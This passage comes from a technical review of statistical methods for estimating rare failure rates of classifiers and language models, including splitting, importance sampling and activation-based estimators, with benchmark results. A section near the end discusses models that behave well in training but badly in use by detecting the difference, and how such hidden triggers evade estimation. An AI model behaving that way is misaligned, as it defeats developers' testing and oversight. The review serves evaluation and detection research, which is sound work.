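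Their proof requires the scores to have a continuous density at each level. Word substitutions produce only finitely many texts and scores, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. It also gives little indication of how accurate the estimate will be with 1,000 particles and ten moves each.

### Tests on image and control networks

Webb and colleagues first tested their algorithm on a small six-input network that predicts whether two cars will collide. The test set has 500 properties, and exact methods had already shown that 172 can be violated and the other 328 can't. They ran the algorithm with 10,000 particles, 1,000 moves and $\rho = 0.1$, and compared it with direct sampling using 10 billion draws.

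Both methods returned zero for all 328 properties that can't be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172 properties that can be violated, while direct sampling returned zero for eight of those with the rarest violations. The two methods agreed where violations were common enough for direct sampling to measure. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for direct sampling.

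Keeping a larger share of the particles at each level should, in theory, make the estimate less variable. But keeping 25% or 50% introduced bias in the experiments, probably because it takes more levels to reach a failure and the errors from imperfect moves build up. Using more moves reduced the bias at 25% and 50% but made little difference at 10%.

Image classifiers were harder. On handwritten digits, 250 moves per level gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. Small colour photographs, which have about four times as many input values, needed more moves, and the tests used up to 2,000. Webb and colleagues also tried a network with two million parameters, using only 300 particles because of memory limits. The estimates agreed with direct sampling where the two could be compared, and took 5 to 15 minutes instead of an hour.

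The last experiment measured failure rates while a digit classifier was being trained to resist small changes to the pixels of its input images. The estimates had a floor of $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$. Training made the network more robust to changes twice as large as the ones it was trained on. For changes three times as large, robustness began to decline after about 20 rounds of training.

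These runs used far more moves than the example in the review. With 10,000 particles and 1,000 moves, each level requires 10 million network evaluations. That is quick for a network with six inputs, but a language model processing 1,000 texts per second would need almost three hours per level.

### A version for word substitution

Applying the algorithm to text requires a way to make small random moves between rewordings. The following version is an untested illustration.

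Suppose all texts in the perturbation space are equally probable. The sampler proposes a move by picking one replaceable position at random and redrawing its word from the substitution set. It rejects the new text if the text exceeds the limit on changed words or scores below the level, and accepts it otherwise.

Suppose the level is −1.07 and a particle has a score of −0.9. Redrawing "film" as "picture" gives −1.2, so the particle stays. On a later move, redrawing it as "flick" gives −0.6, and the particle moves.

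With $m$ positions and $v_i$ words in the set at position $i$, the probability of proposing a particular new word there is $1/(m v_i)$. The reverse change has the same probability, so the fraction in the Metropolis-Hastings formula is 1.

Other perturbation distributions change the fraction. If the number of changes in the 20-word review is drawn first, a particular text with five changes is one-sixteenth as probable as one with four. If the score is high enough, a move from four changes to five is accepted one time in 16, and the reverse move is always accepted.

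The limit on changes also makes it hard for particles to move around. A particle with five changed words can't change another position until it restores one, and the intermediate text may score too low to be accepted. A swap avoids this by restoring one changed word and changing a word at another position in a single move. A swap is as likely to be proposed as its reverse, so the acceptance rule stays the same.

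Ten moves are probably too few. On average, ten single-word moves leave three of a particle's five changed words untouched, so copies of the same text remain very similar. If 1,000 particles carry only as much information as 250 independent ones, the relative error in the example nearly doubles. A hundred moves would reach almost every position and take up to 601,000 calls, about a hundredth of the number direct sampling requires. The 1,000 moves that Webb and colleagues used would take up to 6 million calls, a tenth of the number for direct sampling.

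Webb and colleagues suggest using gradients to choose better moves, but words can't be changed gradually in the direction of a gradient. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses gradient-guided moves for splitting on a model's internal activations, which are continuous.

### Tied scores

Suppose that 40 of 1,000 particles score above −1 and another 260 score exactly −1. The level is the 100th-highest score, which is −1, so 30% of the particles are at or above it. If a program records a factor of 0.1 without checking and continues with all 300 of these particles, its final estimate will be three times too low.

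Webb and colleagues' program avoids this error by counting the actual share, but it can run forever. If every particle has the same score and no move produces a higher one, the factor is 1 at every step, so the running estimate never reaches the floor that would stop the program.

Ties are likely in text. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, values between 8 and 16 come in steps of 1/16, so different texts can easily have the same logit gap. Several particles may also be the same text. In the space of 51,625,476 rewordings, a failure rate of $3 \times 10^{-7}$ means about 15 failing texts, and level 6 leaves only about 52 distinct texts among 1,000 particles.

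Walter shows that the usual estimate doesn't converge to the true probability when scores tie, and derives corrected versions. One version gives each particle a random number between 0 and 1 and uses it to rank particles with equal scores. A new text with the same score as the level passes only if its random number is higher. The level can then rise in small steps through a group of tied texts, and the estimate has the same statistical properties as if the scores were continuous. Walter demonstrates the corrections on Boolean satisfiability, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that a formula is true. This discrete problem is closer to word substitution than problems involving cars or images are.

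Random numbers make the arithmetic correct but don't help the particles find higher-scoring texts. If the particles can't find any, the estimate shrinks until it reaches the floor and the program returns zero.

### Failures that the particles can't reach

Suppose the model fails on the 20-word review only when four particular replacement words appear together. With at most five changes, 81 texts contain all four, so the failure rate is 1 in 637,000. Whether splitting finds these texts depends on how the score changes when only some of the four words are present.

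If each word raises the score a little, the method works well. The first sample will include texts with one of the words, those texts will tend to survive, and their copies can gain the other words one at a time.

If the words lower the score until all four are present, a particle would have to pass through lower-scoring texts to reach the failing ones, and the algorithm rejects those moves once the level is high. Changing several words at once helps, but there are so many combinations that the right one rarely comes up.

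If the four words affect the score only when all of them are present, splitting selects texts with other words that raise the score, whether or not those texts contain some of the four. The first 1,000 texts have only a 0.16% chance of including a failing one, so almost every run will return zero or stop at failures of some other kind. A low estimate from splitting is therefore weak evidence against hidden triggers.

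Running the algorithm several times shows how much the estimates vary, and they will disagree if one run finds failures that the others missed. But if every run misses the same failures, the estimates will agree closely on a rate that is too low.

A judge program that returns only "pass" or "fail" is useless as a score for splitting, because all passing texts tie. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which deals with random responses to a fixed prompt, describes the ideal score for a partly written response as the probability that the rare event will still occur. This score is hard to learn because examples of the event are rare. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset note that, for random processes, the ideal score at the starting point is the probability one wants to estimate, so anyone who knew it would not need splitting.

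### RARETRAP: splitting on whole prompts

Eshra and colleagues applied subset simulation to language models with a tool called RARETRAP, which needs only the text of the responses. It measures how often random prompts cause two kinds of runaway response, those with at least 20,000 tokens and those with a repetition score of at least 0.99. The repetition score is 1 minus the product of the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-token sequences. Length and repetition are both useful scores because they can rise gradually.

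RARETRAP generates each prompt from 200 standard normal random numbers so that the prompt can change in small steps. Each of the prompt's 40 positions has its own fixed formula, which turns all 200 numbers into a point in the word-vector space of a small "surrogate" model. The spread of these points follows that of the surrogate's token vectors. The token nearest to each point fills that position, and the tested model receives the 40 tokens as ordinary text.

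A move changes the 200 numbers slightly and keeps the change if the new response is still at or above the level. RARETRAP draws 1,000 prompts and keeps the top 100. It makes nine moves from each of these and keeps the result of every move. This gives a new set of 1,000 prompts for only 900 more responses, far fewer than ten moves per particle would need, but prompts from the same chain can be very similar. If at least 20 of the first 200 prompts cause the failure, the program reports the share that do and stops.

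The table shows the results with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, so all the models faced the same distribution of prompts:

| Model | Responses of 20,000 tokens or more | Responses generated | Highly repetitive responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 200 | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.0% | 200 | 22.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 9.0% | 1,900 | 7.4% |
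| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% | 1,900 | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 1,900 | 6.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.6% | 1,900 | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning effort tested) | 1.3% | 1,900 | – |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 0.93% | 2,800 | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 2,800 | 0.61% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% | 2,800 | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (high reasoning effort) | 0.034% | 3,700 | – |

The third column gives the number of responses used for the length estimate. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.023% with medium reasoning effort and a threshold of 6,000 tokens.

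Most of these rates are too high for splitting to save much. For GPT-OSS-20B, 1,900 direct samples would measure the rate of long responses with a relative error of 17%, while splitting could at best reach 12% with the same number. The saving is larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6. At its estimated rate, 3,700 direct samples would contain about one long response on average. Splitting could reach a relative error of 17% if the prompts were independent, and direct sampling would need about 100,000 responses for that. (The two commercial models also used random decoding, so a prompt that RARETRAP kept for its long response might have given a shorter one on another try.)

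Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four cases, two for each kind of failure. In every case, the average of five runs fell within the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from direct sampling, as did most of the individual runs. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons cover, and say that much lower estimates remain untested. They acknowledge that tied scores can bias the results and that their program doesn't correct for ties.

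The estimates depend heavily on how the prompts are made. Nemotron-Nano-9B gave overlong responses to 54.5% of prompts when it was its own surrogate, compared with 0.93% when Qwen3-0.6B was the surrogate. For Qwen3-14B, increasing the prompt length from 40 to 80 tokens lowered the estimate from 0.39% to 0.086%. When Qwen3-14B was its own surrogate and the prompts came from 100 random numbers instead of 200, the first two levels were both 275 tokens. The paper reports no estimate for that run, which used 5,500 responses and six sets of prompts.

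Most of the prompts are also unreadable strings of characters from several writing systems, with no original text to reword and no correct answer to preserve. Eshra and colleagues describe the probabilities as "controlled reference measures" for comparing models, not as estimates of how often these failures happen in actual use.

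## Importance sampling and activation methods tested against known probabilities

Importance sampling draws texts from a proposal distribution in which failures are common, then corrects for the change of distribution. With a good proposal, a few thousand texts can be enough to measure a failure rate of one in a million. But a bad proposal can produce an estimate that is far too low and still looks precise, and researchers can't detect the error from the sample alone. They have therefore tested the method on small models and narrow tasks, where they could find the true probabilities by brute force.

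### Reweighting the draws

Let $D$ be the perturbation distribution and $Q$ the proposal distribution. Multiplying and dividing each term of the failure rate by $Q(x')$ leaves the sum unchanged:

$$p = \sum_{x'} D(x')\,F(x') = \sum_{x'} Q(x')\,\frac{D(x')}{Q(x')}\,F(x')$$

The right-hand side is an average over draws from $Q$. To estimate it, draw $n$ texts from $Q$, give each one the weight $w = D/Q$, add up the weights of the failing texts and divide by $n$:

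$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x'_i)\,F(x'_i)$$

If the proposal makes a text 100 times as likely as before, the text counts for a hundredth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased as long as $Q$ gives some probability to every failing text that $D$ can produce. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{x'} \frac{D(x')^2 F(x')}{Q(x')} - p^2\right)$$

*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) includes a proof that the best proposal is proportional to $D \times F$, so it draws only failing texts, in their original proportions. Every draw then has a weight of exactly $p$, and the variance is zero. Building this proposal requires already knowing $p$ and all the failing texts, so practical methods approximate it.

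In the 20-word review, each position again has six equally likely options, but now any number of words can change. If the model fails only when eight specific positions each contain one particular word, the failure rate is $6^{-8}$, or 1 in 1,679,616, and 10,000 direct draws have a 0.6% chance of including a failure.

Suppose a proposal instead picks each of those eight words half the time and each of the other five options a tenth of the time. All eight words then appear together in one draw out of $2^8 = 256$ on average. Each harmful word is three times as likely as before, so a failing text has a weight of $3^{-8}$, or 1 in 6,561. On average, 10,000 draws contain 39 failures, which gives a relative error of 16%. Direct sampling would need about 66 million draws to reach the same error.

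### The failures a proposal misses

Suppose the model also fails when seven of those eight positions contain certain other words. These failures have a probability of $6^{-7}$, six times that of the eight-word failures, so the true failure rate is seven times what it was. The proposal rarely picks the words that cause them:

| | Eight-word failures | Seven-word failures |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under $D$ | 1 in 1,679,616 | 1 in 279,936 |
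| Probability under the proposal | 1 in 256 | 1 in 10 million |
| Expected number in 10,000 draws | 39 | 0.001 |
| Weight of each failing text | 0.00015 | 12 or 60 |

In 999 runs out of 1,000, the sample contains no seven-word failure, and the estimate is about seven times too low, with a reported error of 16%. In the remaining run, a single text with a weight of 12 or 60 makes the estimate about 300 or 1,400 times too high. The method is still unbiased, but almost no individual run gives an estimate close to the true rate. The actual standard error is 33 times the true rate, compared with about five times for direct sampling with 10,000 draws, so the proposal is worse by this measure.

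As with splitting, repeating the run doesn't reveal the missed failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* describes the same problem for random responses, where optimising a proposal to make a rare event common can concentrate the proposal on a few easily found cases.

A standard precaution is defensive sampling, which takes some of the draws from the original distribution $D$. If half come from $D$, no weight can exceed 2, and the standard error in the example falls from 33 times the true rate to six times. This prevents absurdly high estimates, but 98% of runs would still contain no failures of the seven-word kind.

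### Learning a proposal from observed failures

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (99.999%, or one failure in 100,000), Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) learn the proposal from failures, whereas the proposal in the example came from knowing the harmful words. Their inputs are school mathematics problems with blanks for names and numbers, much like the replaceable positions in a review. Changing a number changes the right answer, so these texts aren't admissible perturbations, but a program can compute the new answer, so no human needs to judge the meaning.

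They use the cross-entropy method, which starts with every option in every blank equally likely. In each of ten rounds, it draws a batch of problems and computes, for each blank, the weighted share of the model's failures that contain each option. It then moves each option's probability a tenth of the way towards that share. Defensive draws make up 10% to 50% of the final proposal.

The method works because failures are concentrated in certain problems. In one template, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b came from problems where the fraction of blue golf balls was 2/7. After ten rounds, the method would pick that fraction more than half the time.

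Kim and colleagues tested three models on up to nine templates, with about 100,000 problems per template. A problem counted as failed if most of several responses to it were wrong. The method usually needed less than half as many problems as direct sampling to reach a confidence interval of the same width. The largest reduction was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. There was no reduction on another template, where the same model failed on 2.6% of problems.

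The paper discusses failure rates from 0.025% to 2.6%, well above the one in 100,000 in its title. Rarer failures are a problem because the method can't improve its proposal until it has sampled one. At a rate of one in a million, ten rounds of 100,000 draws have a 37% chance of producing no failures. Where Kim and colleagues saw no failures, they report an ordinary binomial upper bound of 0.00053%.

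They also report results only for settings where about 99% of the 99% confidence intervals contained the true rate, which they knew from a very large number of simulated draws. This is fair for comparing efficiency, but someone who doesn't know the true rate can't filter settings this way.

### A benchmark of rare tokens

Wu and Hilton built a benchmark for much rarer events, with random inputs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how often a fixed prompt leads to a rare response. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* does the same using importance sampling.

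Wu and Hilton used three small language models with one, two and four layers (large models have dozens). The inputs are random and 21 to 34 tokens long, and the rare event is that a chosen target token gets the highest logit. The eight input distributions include random English words, random Spanish words, pieces of Python code, strings of hexadecimal digits, and a letter game in which the input reads "A for American R for Return" and so on, ending with a random letter and "for". Apart from the fixed parts, each token is drawn independently.

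The true probabilities came from running each model on $2^{32}$ inputs (4.3 billion) from each distribution. The test used up to 256 target tokens per model and distribution, almost 6,000 in all, with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method had a budget of roughly $2^{16}$ (65,536) model calls per estimate. A direct sample of that size contains an average of 0.66 successes for a token with probability $10^{-5}$, and almost none for one with probability $10^{-9}$.

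### Searching the inputs with gradients

A gradient measures how much a small change to each input number would change an output. For text, it gives a rough estimate of how much each possible replacement token would raise the target's logit. Both of Wu and Hilton's importance samplers use gradients to build a proposal, so they need no successful input to start.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) treats every position separately. If $D_i(t)$ is the original probability of token $t$ at position $i$, and $s_i(t)$ is the average gradient for that token, the proposal is

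$$Q_i(t) \propto D_i(t)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{s_i(t)}{T}\right)$$

With $T = 1$, a token that raises the target's logit by 2 becomes about seven times as likely, compared with a token that has no effect. The proposal depends on the average gradient over the inputs it draws, so the program improves the two together. It draws a batch of 256 inputs, updates the gradients and then the proposal, and repeats this 256 times. The final estimate is the average over all the batches.

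ITGIS misses effects that depend on combinations of tokens. Wu and Hilton give the example of a target whose logit is high only when the last two tokens match. No token raises the logit on its own, so the effect does not appear in the averages.

Metropolis-Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input instead. If $z(x')$ is the target's logit, its proposal is

$$Q(x') \propto D(x')\,\exp\!\left(\frac{z(x')}{T}\right)$$

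Nobody can draw directly from this distribution, so MHIS takes random walks through the inputs. Each step picks a position, uses the gradient to suggest a new token there, and accepts or rejects it with the Metropolis-Hastings rule from the previous section. The program runs 32 walks at once and discards the first third of each. The constant that makes $Q$ add up to 1 is also unknown. Estimating it from the same walks gives

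$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_i F(x'_i)\,e^{-z(x'_i)/T}}{\sum_i e^{-z(x'_i)/T}}$$

The largest terms in the denominator come from inputs with a low target logit, which the walks tend not to visit. But Wu and Hilton report that most of the error comes from other steps. One possible source is that a walk can get stuck among similar inputs. *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (2026) describes this general weakness of such methods.

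### Estimating without finding a success

Importance sampling needs at least one success to give an estimate above zero. Wu and Hilton's other two methods can do so without any successes by fitting a distribution to the model's logits or its activations (the numbers it computes internally) on ordinary random inputs.

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), a simple baseline, fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, much as RoMA fits one to a classifier's confidence.

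For 65,536 random inputs, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the 512 activations that the model turns directly into logits. It transforms them so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then finds the direction in which the smallest departure from the average would produce the target. It splits each set of activations into a part $a$ along that direction and a remainder $b$. Combining every $a$ with every $b$ gives 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations, and QLD computes the share that produces the target. Sorting the values of $a$ makes this fast.

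For example, suppose the target needs an unusual $a$ and an unusual $b$, each found in one input out of 10,000. If the two are independent, they occur together once in 100 million inputs, so direct sampling would need about 100 million runs to see this once. QLD pairs every $a$ with every $b$, so 10,000 runs give 100 million combinations, of which about one on average will reach the target.

Independence is a strong assumption, because the rescaling only removes correlation. If the unusual values of $a$ and $b$ never occurred together, the true probability would be zero, but QLD would still estimate one in 100 million. The advantage also disappears when the failure depends on only one part, since recombining adds no new values of $a$ or $b$.

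### How close the estimates came

Many of the raw estimates were zero, which makes relative error unusable as a measure. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every estimate $\hat p$ to $a\hat p^{\,c} + b$, fitting the constants to the known probabilities. They tested each token with constants fitted to the other tokens. The table shows the factor by which the adjusted estimates were typically off from the known probabilities, converted from the mean squared error of their logarithms. "Constant" means the same best guess for every token, which is effectively what direct sampling gives here.

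| Model | Constant | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 12.7 | 11.1 | 7.1 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| 2 layers | 13.7 | 11.9 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 4 layers | 14.0 | 12.4 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling did best on every model. GLD did only slightly better than the constant, even though Wu and Hilton fitted its formula to the known probabilities. Its weak result is further evidence against extending a normal curve into the tail.

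ITGIS got worse as the models got deeper, while MHIS improved slightly. Wu and Hilton attribute this to deeper models responding more to combinations of tokens. The letter game fits this explanation, because a model that has learned the pattern would look up which word followed the same letter earlier, which depends on two positions at once. In that game, with four layers, MHIS was off by a factor of 2.7 and ITGIS by 8.5. On Spanish words, though, MHIS (9.0) did worse than both ITGIS (6.4) and QLD (7.8).

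QLD improved with more samples but levelled off while still less accurate than importance sampling. More samples would have reduced random error, so the remaining error probably comes from QLD's independence assumption.

The fitted formula makes all the methods look better than they would in real use. The constant $a$ would fully correct a method whose estimates were always 100 times too low, but someone estimating an unknown probability has no known answers to fit the constants to.

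### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, objected to that adjustment and evaluated the methods on the same benchmark without it. They also added their own method, GA-AMLS, which applies multilevel splitting to activations instead of texts. Its score is the gap between the target's logit and the highest other logit.

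The method needs a distribution over activations to determine which ones are plausible. Parulekar and Liu rescale the activations as QLD does, then assume each independently follows a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom. The run uses 2,000 particles, keeps 40% at each level and makes 900 moves per particle per level. The gradient of the fitted distribution steers these moves towards typical activations.

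Ordinary splitting assumes no shape for the tail, but this version does, since its particles come from the fitted curve. It estimates how often the target would appear if activations really followed that curve. The choice of curve matters a lot. Parulekar and Liu tested 12 tokens from the hexadecimal distribution on the two-layer model and counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low:

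| Assumed distribution | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0% |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 8% |
| Student's t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
| Normal | 92% |

The choice of distribution hardly mattered on Python code and English words. They chose the Student's t using tokens with probabilities of $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$, which direct sampling can measure. Others could sensibly copy this procedure, but a distribution that works at one in 10,000 may still fail at one in a billion.

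Treating the activations as independent also causes some of the errors. A version in which extreme values tend to occur together reduced the 8% to zero. The particles may also reach some activations that don't correspond to any text.

One estimate with this method took 408 seconds for the two-layer model, compared with 132 for MHIS, 72 for ITGIS and 1.3 for QLD. The method used about 40 times as many arithmetic operations as MHIS, so the comparison isn't between equal amounts of compute.

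### What a wrong estimate costs

To rank methods, one has to decide how bad each kind of error is. Wu and Hilton's main measure was the Itakura-Saito loss:

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1$$

The loss depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, so a tenfold error in a given direction gives the same loss however rare the event is. An underestimate gives a larger loss than an overestimate by the same factor, and an estimate of zero gives an infinite loss.

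Parulekar and Liu generalise it. Leaving out an optional extra weight for rarer events, their Shifted-Power Bregman loss is

$$p^{\alpha-2}\int_{p}^{\hat p} (t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite at zero. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how much worse it is to estimate too low than too high. At $\alpha = 1.5$ the two cost about the same, and at $\alpha = 2$ with $\varepsilon = 0$ the formula is the Itakura-Saito loss. For a true probability of $10^{-7}$ and the values of $\varepsilon$ in the main comparison, the losses are:

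| Estimate | Loss at $\alpha = 1.5$ | Loss at $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 58 | 989 |
| Zero | 334 | 303,000 |

The exponent reverses the ranking of the two activation methods, as the average losses show:

| Model | $\alpha$ | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
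| 1 layer | 1.5 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers | 1.5 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers | 1.5 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 layer | 2 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 2 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

QLD's estimates are usually too high, which costs little at $\alpha = 2$. GA-AMLS is less biased overall but sometimes far too low. The importance samplers, the best methods in Wu and Hilton's comparison, come last in both halves of the table because they often return zero. (Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public QLD program, which improved its results.)

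The right exponent depends on the purpose, but there is an argument for 2. Suppose a tester thinks a failure rate is equally likely to be $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-8}$. At $\alpha = 2$, the estimate with the lowest expected loss is the average of the two, about $5 \times 10^{-7}$. At $\alpha = 1.5$, it is $10^{-7}$. Over 100 million uses, the tester should expect about 50 failures, which matches the estimate at $\alpha = 2$. The estimate that minimizes the even-handed loss, $\alpha = 1.5$, is five times too low for planning.

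The averages also don't show that any of these methods is ready for use. Guessing $10^{-7}$ for every token would never give a loss above 16.2 at $\alpha = 1.5$, because all the true values are within a factor of 100 of that guess, while GA-AMLS's best average is 17. At $\alpha = 2$, the best constant guess in Wu and Hilton's tests had an average loss of about 2.6, while QLD's best average here is 8. A constant guess can't distinguish one token from another, and choosing it requires knowing the range of the answers, which a real user wouldn't know. But the comparison shows that a few terrible estimates dominate the averages.

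The penalty for a zero estimate is also somewhat arbitrary. It depends on $\varepsilon$ and, unlike the penalty for other errors, on how rare the event is. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the penalty is about 3,400 if the true probability is $10^{-5}$ and only 30 if it is $10^{-9}$. Parulekar and Liu found that increasing $\varepsilon$ steeply reduced the importance samplers' losses but left the main comparisons between QLD and GA-AMLS unchanged over nearly the whole range.

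The known probabilities are themselves uncertain for the rarest tokens. At a probability of $10^{-9}$, the 4.3 billion runs contain about four successes, which gives the estimate a relative error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed tokens with fewer than 20 successes, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model at $\alpha = 1.5$.

### From rare tokens to reworded texts

The benchmark is similar in structure to the problem of testing a large model on reworded texts. It draws most of its tokens independently, and rewording a review from a substitution set at each position works the same way if there is no limit on changes. If a classifier answers "positive" or "negative", a wrong answer is also a single token with the highest logit. ITGIS and MHIS would need only the list of allowed words at each position, and the search would be much smaller, with six options per position instead of thousands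 of tokens.

A limit on the number of changes makes the positions depend on each other. MHIS could reject moves that exceed the limit. ITGIS would have to discard texts with too many changes and correct the weights for the share it discards.

Model size is a bigger obstacle. The results for one, two and four layers suggest that treating positions separately works less well in deeper models, but three small models are too few to show how well MHIS would work with dozens of layers. Computing the gradients also requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give outsiders. Estimating one failure rate for one text with 65,536 calls takes about 18 hours at one call per second.

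The benchmark defines its event by the output alone, so it also avoids the question of whether rewording a text changes its meaning. With reworded texts, a proposal distribution could concentrate on rewordings that change the correct answer. People would have to check the recorded failures, as with direct sampling, but should focus mostly on those with the largest weights.

Most serious failures involve long responses, not single tokens. Wu and Hilton acknowledge this and point out that a developer could block a dangerous token. Both papers list their use of independent tokens and one-token events as limitations.

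Existing tools would allow a closer test. In about 14 hours, a small classifier that processes 1,000 texts per second could run through all the rewordings of the 20-word review that have at most five changes. This would give an exact failure rate to compare with every method's estimate. The test would still cover only small models and short texts, but it would test rewordings directly and have no sampling error in the true values.

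### Lowering the estimate by training

Wu and Hilton's larger aim is to prevent rare failures, and they suggest training a model to lower its own estimated failure rate. With importance sampling, this turns out to be close to something developers already do. Replace the failure indicator with $h(x')$, the model's probability of giving the bad output, so that the estimate changes smoothly with the model's parameters $\theta$. Its gradient is

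$$\nabla_\theta\,\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x'_i)\,\nabla_\theta h(x'_i)$$

Texts with $h$ close to zero contribute almost nothing to this gradient, so training on it is a weighted form of adversarial training, which finds texts on which the model fails and trains it to stop failing on them. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) applies a related idea to responses, sampling bad outputs that the current model is relatively likely to produce and training the model to make them less likely.

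Adversarial training needs failing inputs, so it cannot proceed if the search finds none. QLD gives a positive estimate of the failure rate even without a failing text, and a developer could in principle lower that estimate through training. In this sense, minimising an estimated failure rate includes adversarial training as a special case and also allows other kinds of training.

Wu and Hilton are most interested in a model that behaves well in training and badly in use because it detects the difference. Searching for inputs that trigger the bad behaviour might be hopeless. They compare this to a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but that code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

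The hash example shows that estimating can be easier than searching, but it doesn't show that activation methods would detect a hidden trigger. QLD recombines activations from ordinary random inputs. If only the trigger produces the relevant activations, and the trigger isn't among the 65,536 inputs, no combination will contain those activations. Wu and Hilton call QLD an early proof of concept.

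Training on an estimate could also make the estimate less reliable. In the review with two kinds of failure, importance sampling detects only the eight-word kind. If a developer trained the model until this estimate reached zero, the training would have removed only a seventh of the failure rate. With QLD, training might lower the estimate by changing how activations depend on each other, which the method doesn't account for, while the real failures remained. A developer who trains on one estimate would therefore need to check the result with a different method.

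## When both the wording and the response vary

In the previous section's benchmark, only the input was random. Deployed models usually choose their tokens at random too, so a tester has to sample both wordings and responses and decide how to divide a limited budget between them.

### Splitting the variance

As before, $h(x')$ is the probability of a failure on wording $x'$, and the total failure rate is its average over wordings, $p = \mathbb{E}[h(x')]$.

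To estimate it, draw $m$ wordings and $k$ responses to each, and take the share of all $mk$ responses that fail. For any one wording, the share of failures among its $k$ responses has mean $h$ and variance $h(1-h)/k$. Across random wordings, the variance of that share is the variance of its mean plus the mean of its variance. Averaging over $m$ independent wordings divides both parts by $m$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{B}{m} + \frac{W}{mk}, \qquad B = \mathrm{Var}\big[h(x')\big], \quad W = \mathbb{E}\big[h(x')(1-h(x'))\big]$$

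$B$ measures how much the failure rate differs between wordings, and $W$ measures the randomness of responses to the same wording. They add up to $p(1-p)$, the variance of one response to one random wording.

Extra responses to the same wordings reduce only the second term. If the total number of responses $n = mk$ is fixed, the variance is $(kB + W)/n$, which is lowest at $k = 1$, when every response gets a new wording. If all wordings have the same failure rate, $B$ is zero and the variance does not depend on $k$.

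New wordings can be expensive, though, for example if a person checks that each one keeps the meaning. Suppose a wording costs as much as $c$ responses. The total cost is $m(c+k)$, and minimising the variance for a given cost leads to

$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{c\,W}{B}}$$

One response per wording also can't show whether failures cluster in certain wordings. Two responses per wording are enough, because the probability that both fail for a random wording is $\mathbb{E}[h^2] = B + p^2$.

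### One bad wording in a thousand

Suppose a request has 1,000 equally likely rewordings. On 999 of them the model fails once in a million responses, and on the last one it fails in a tenth of its responses. The total rate is

$$p = \frac{999 \times 10^{-6} + 0.1}{1{,}000} \approx 0.000101$$

and 99% of it comes from the one bad wording.

A tester picks 50 of the rewordings and draws 1,000 responses to each. The sample misses the bad wording 95% of the time, and the 50,000 responses then probably contain no failures. If the tester wrongly treats those responses as independent, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of 0.00006, which is below the true rate. If the sample does include the bad wording, about 100 responses fail and the estimate is 20 times too high.

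Here $B$ is about 0.00001 and $W$ about 0.00009. The table compares different ways of dividing the same 50,000 responses. It assumes independent draws, so a wording can come up more than once.

| Wordings drawn | Responses to each | Relative error | Chance of missing the bad wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 445% | 95% |
| 500 | 100 | 146% | 61% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 50,000 | 1 | 44% | Practically zero |

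The formula gives three responses per wording if a wording costs as much as one response, and 30 if it costs 100 times as much. With two responses per wording, both would fail in about one of every 100,000 pairs, 1,000 times as often as if every wording had the same failure rate.

### Steering the model towards its failures

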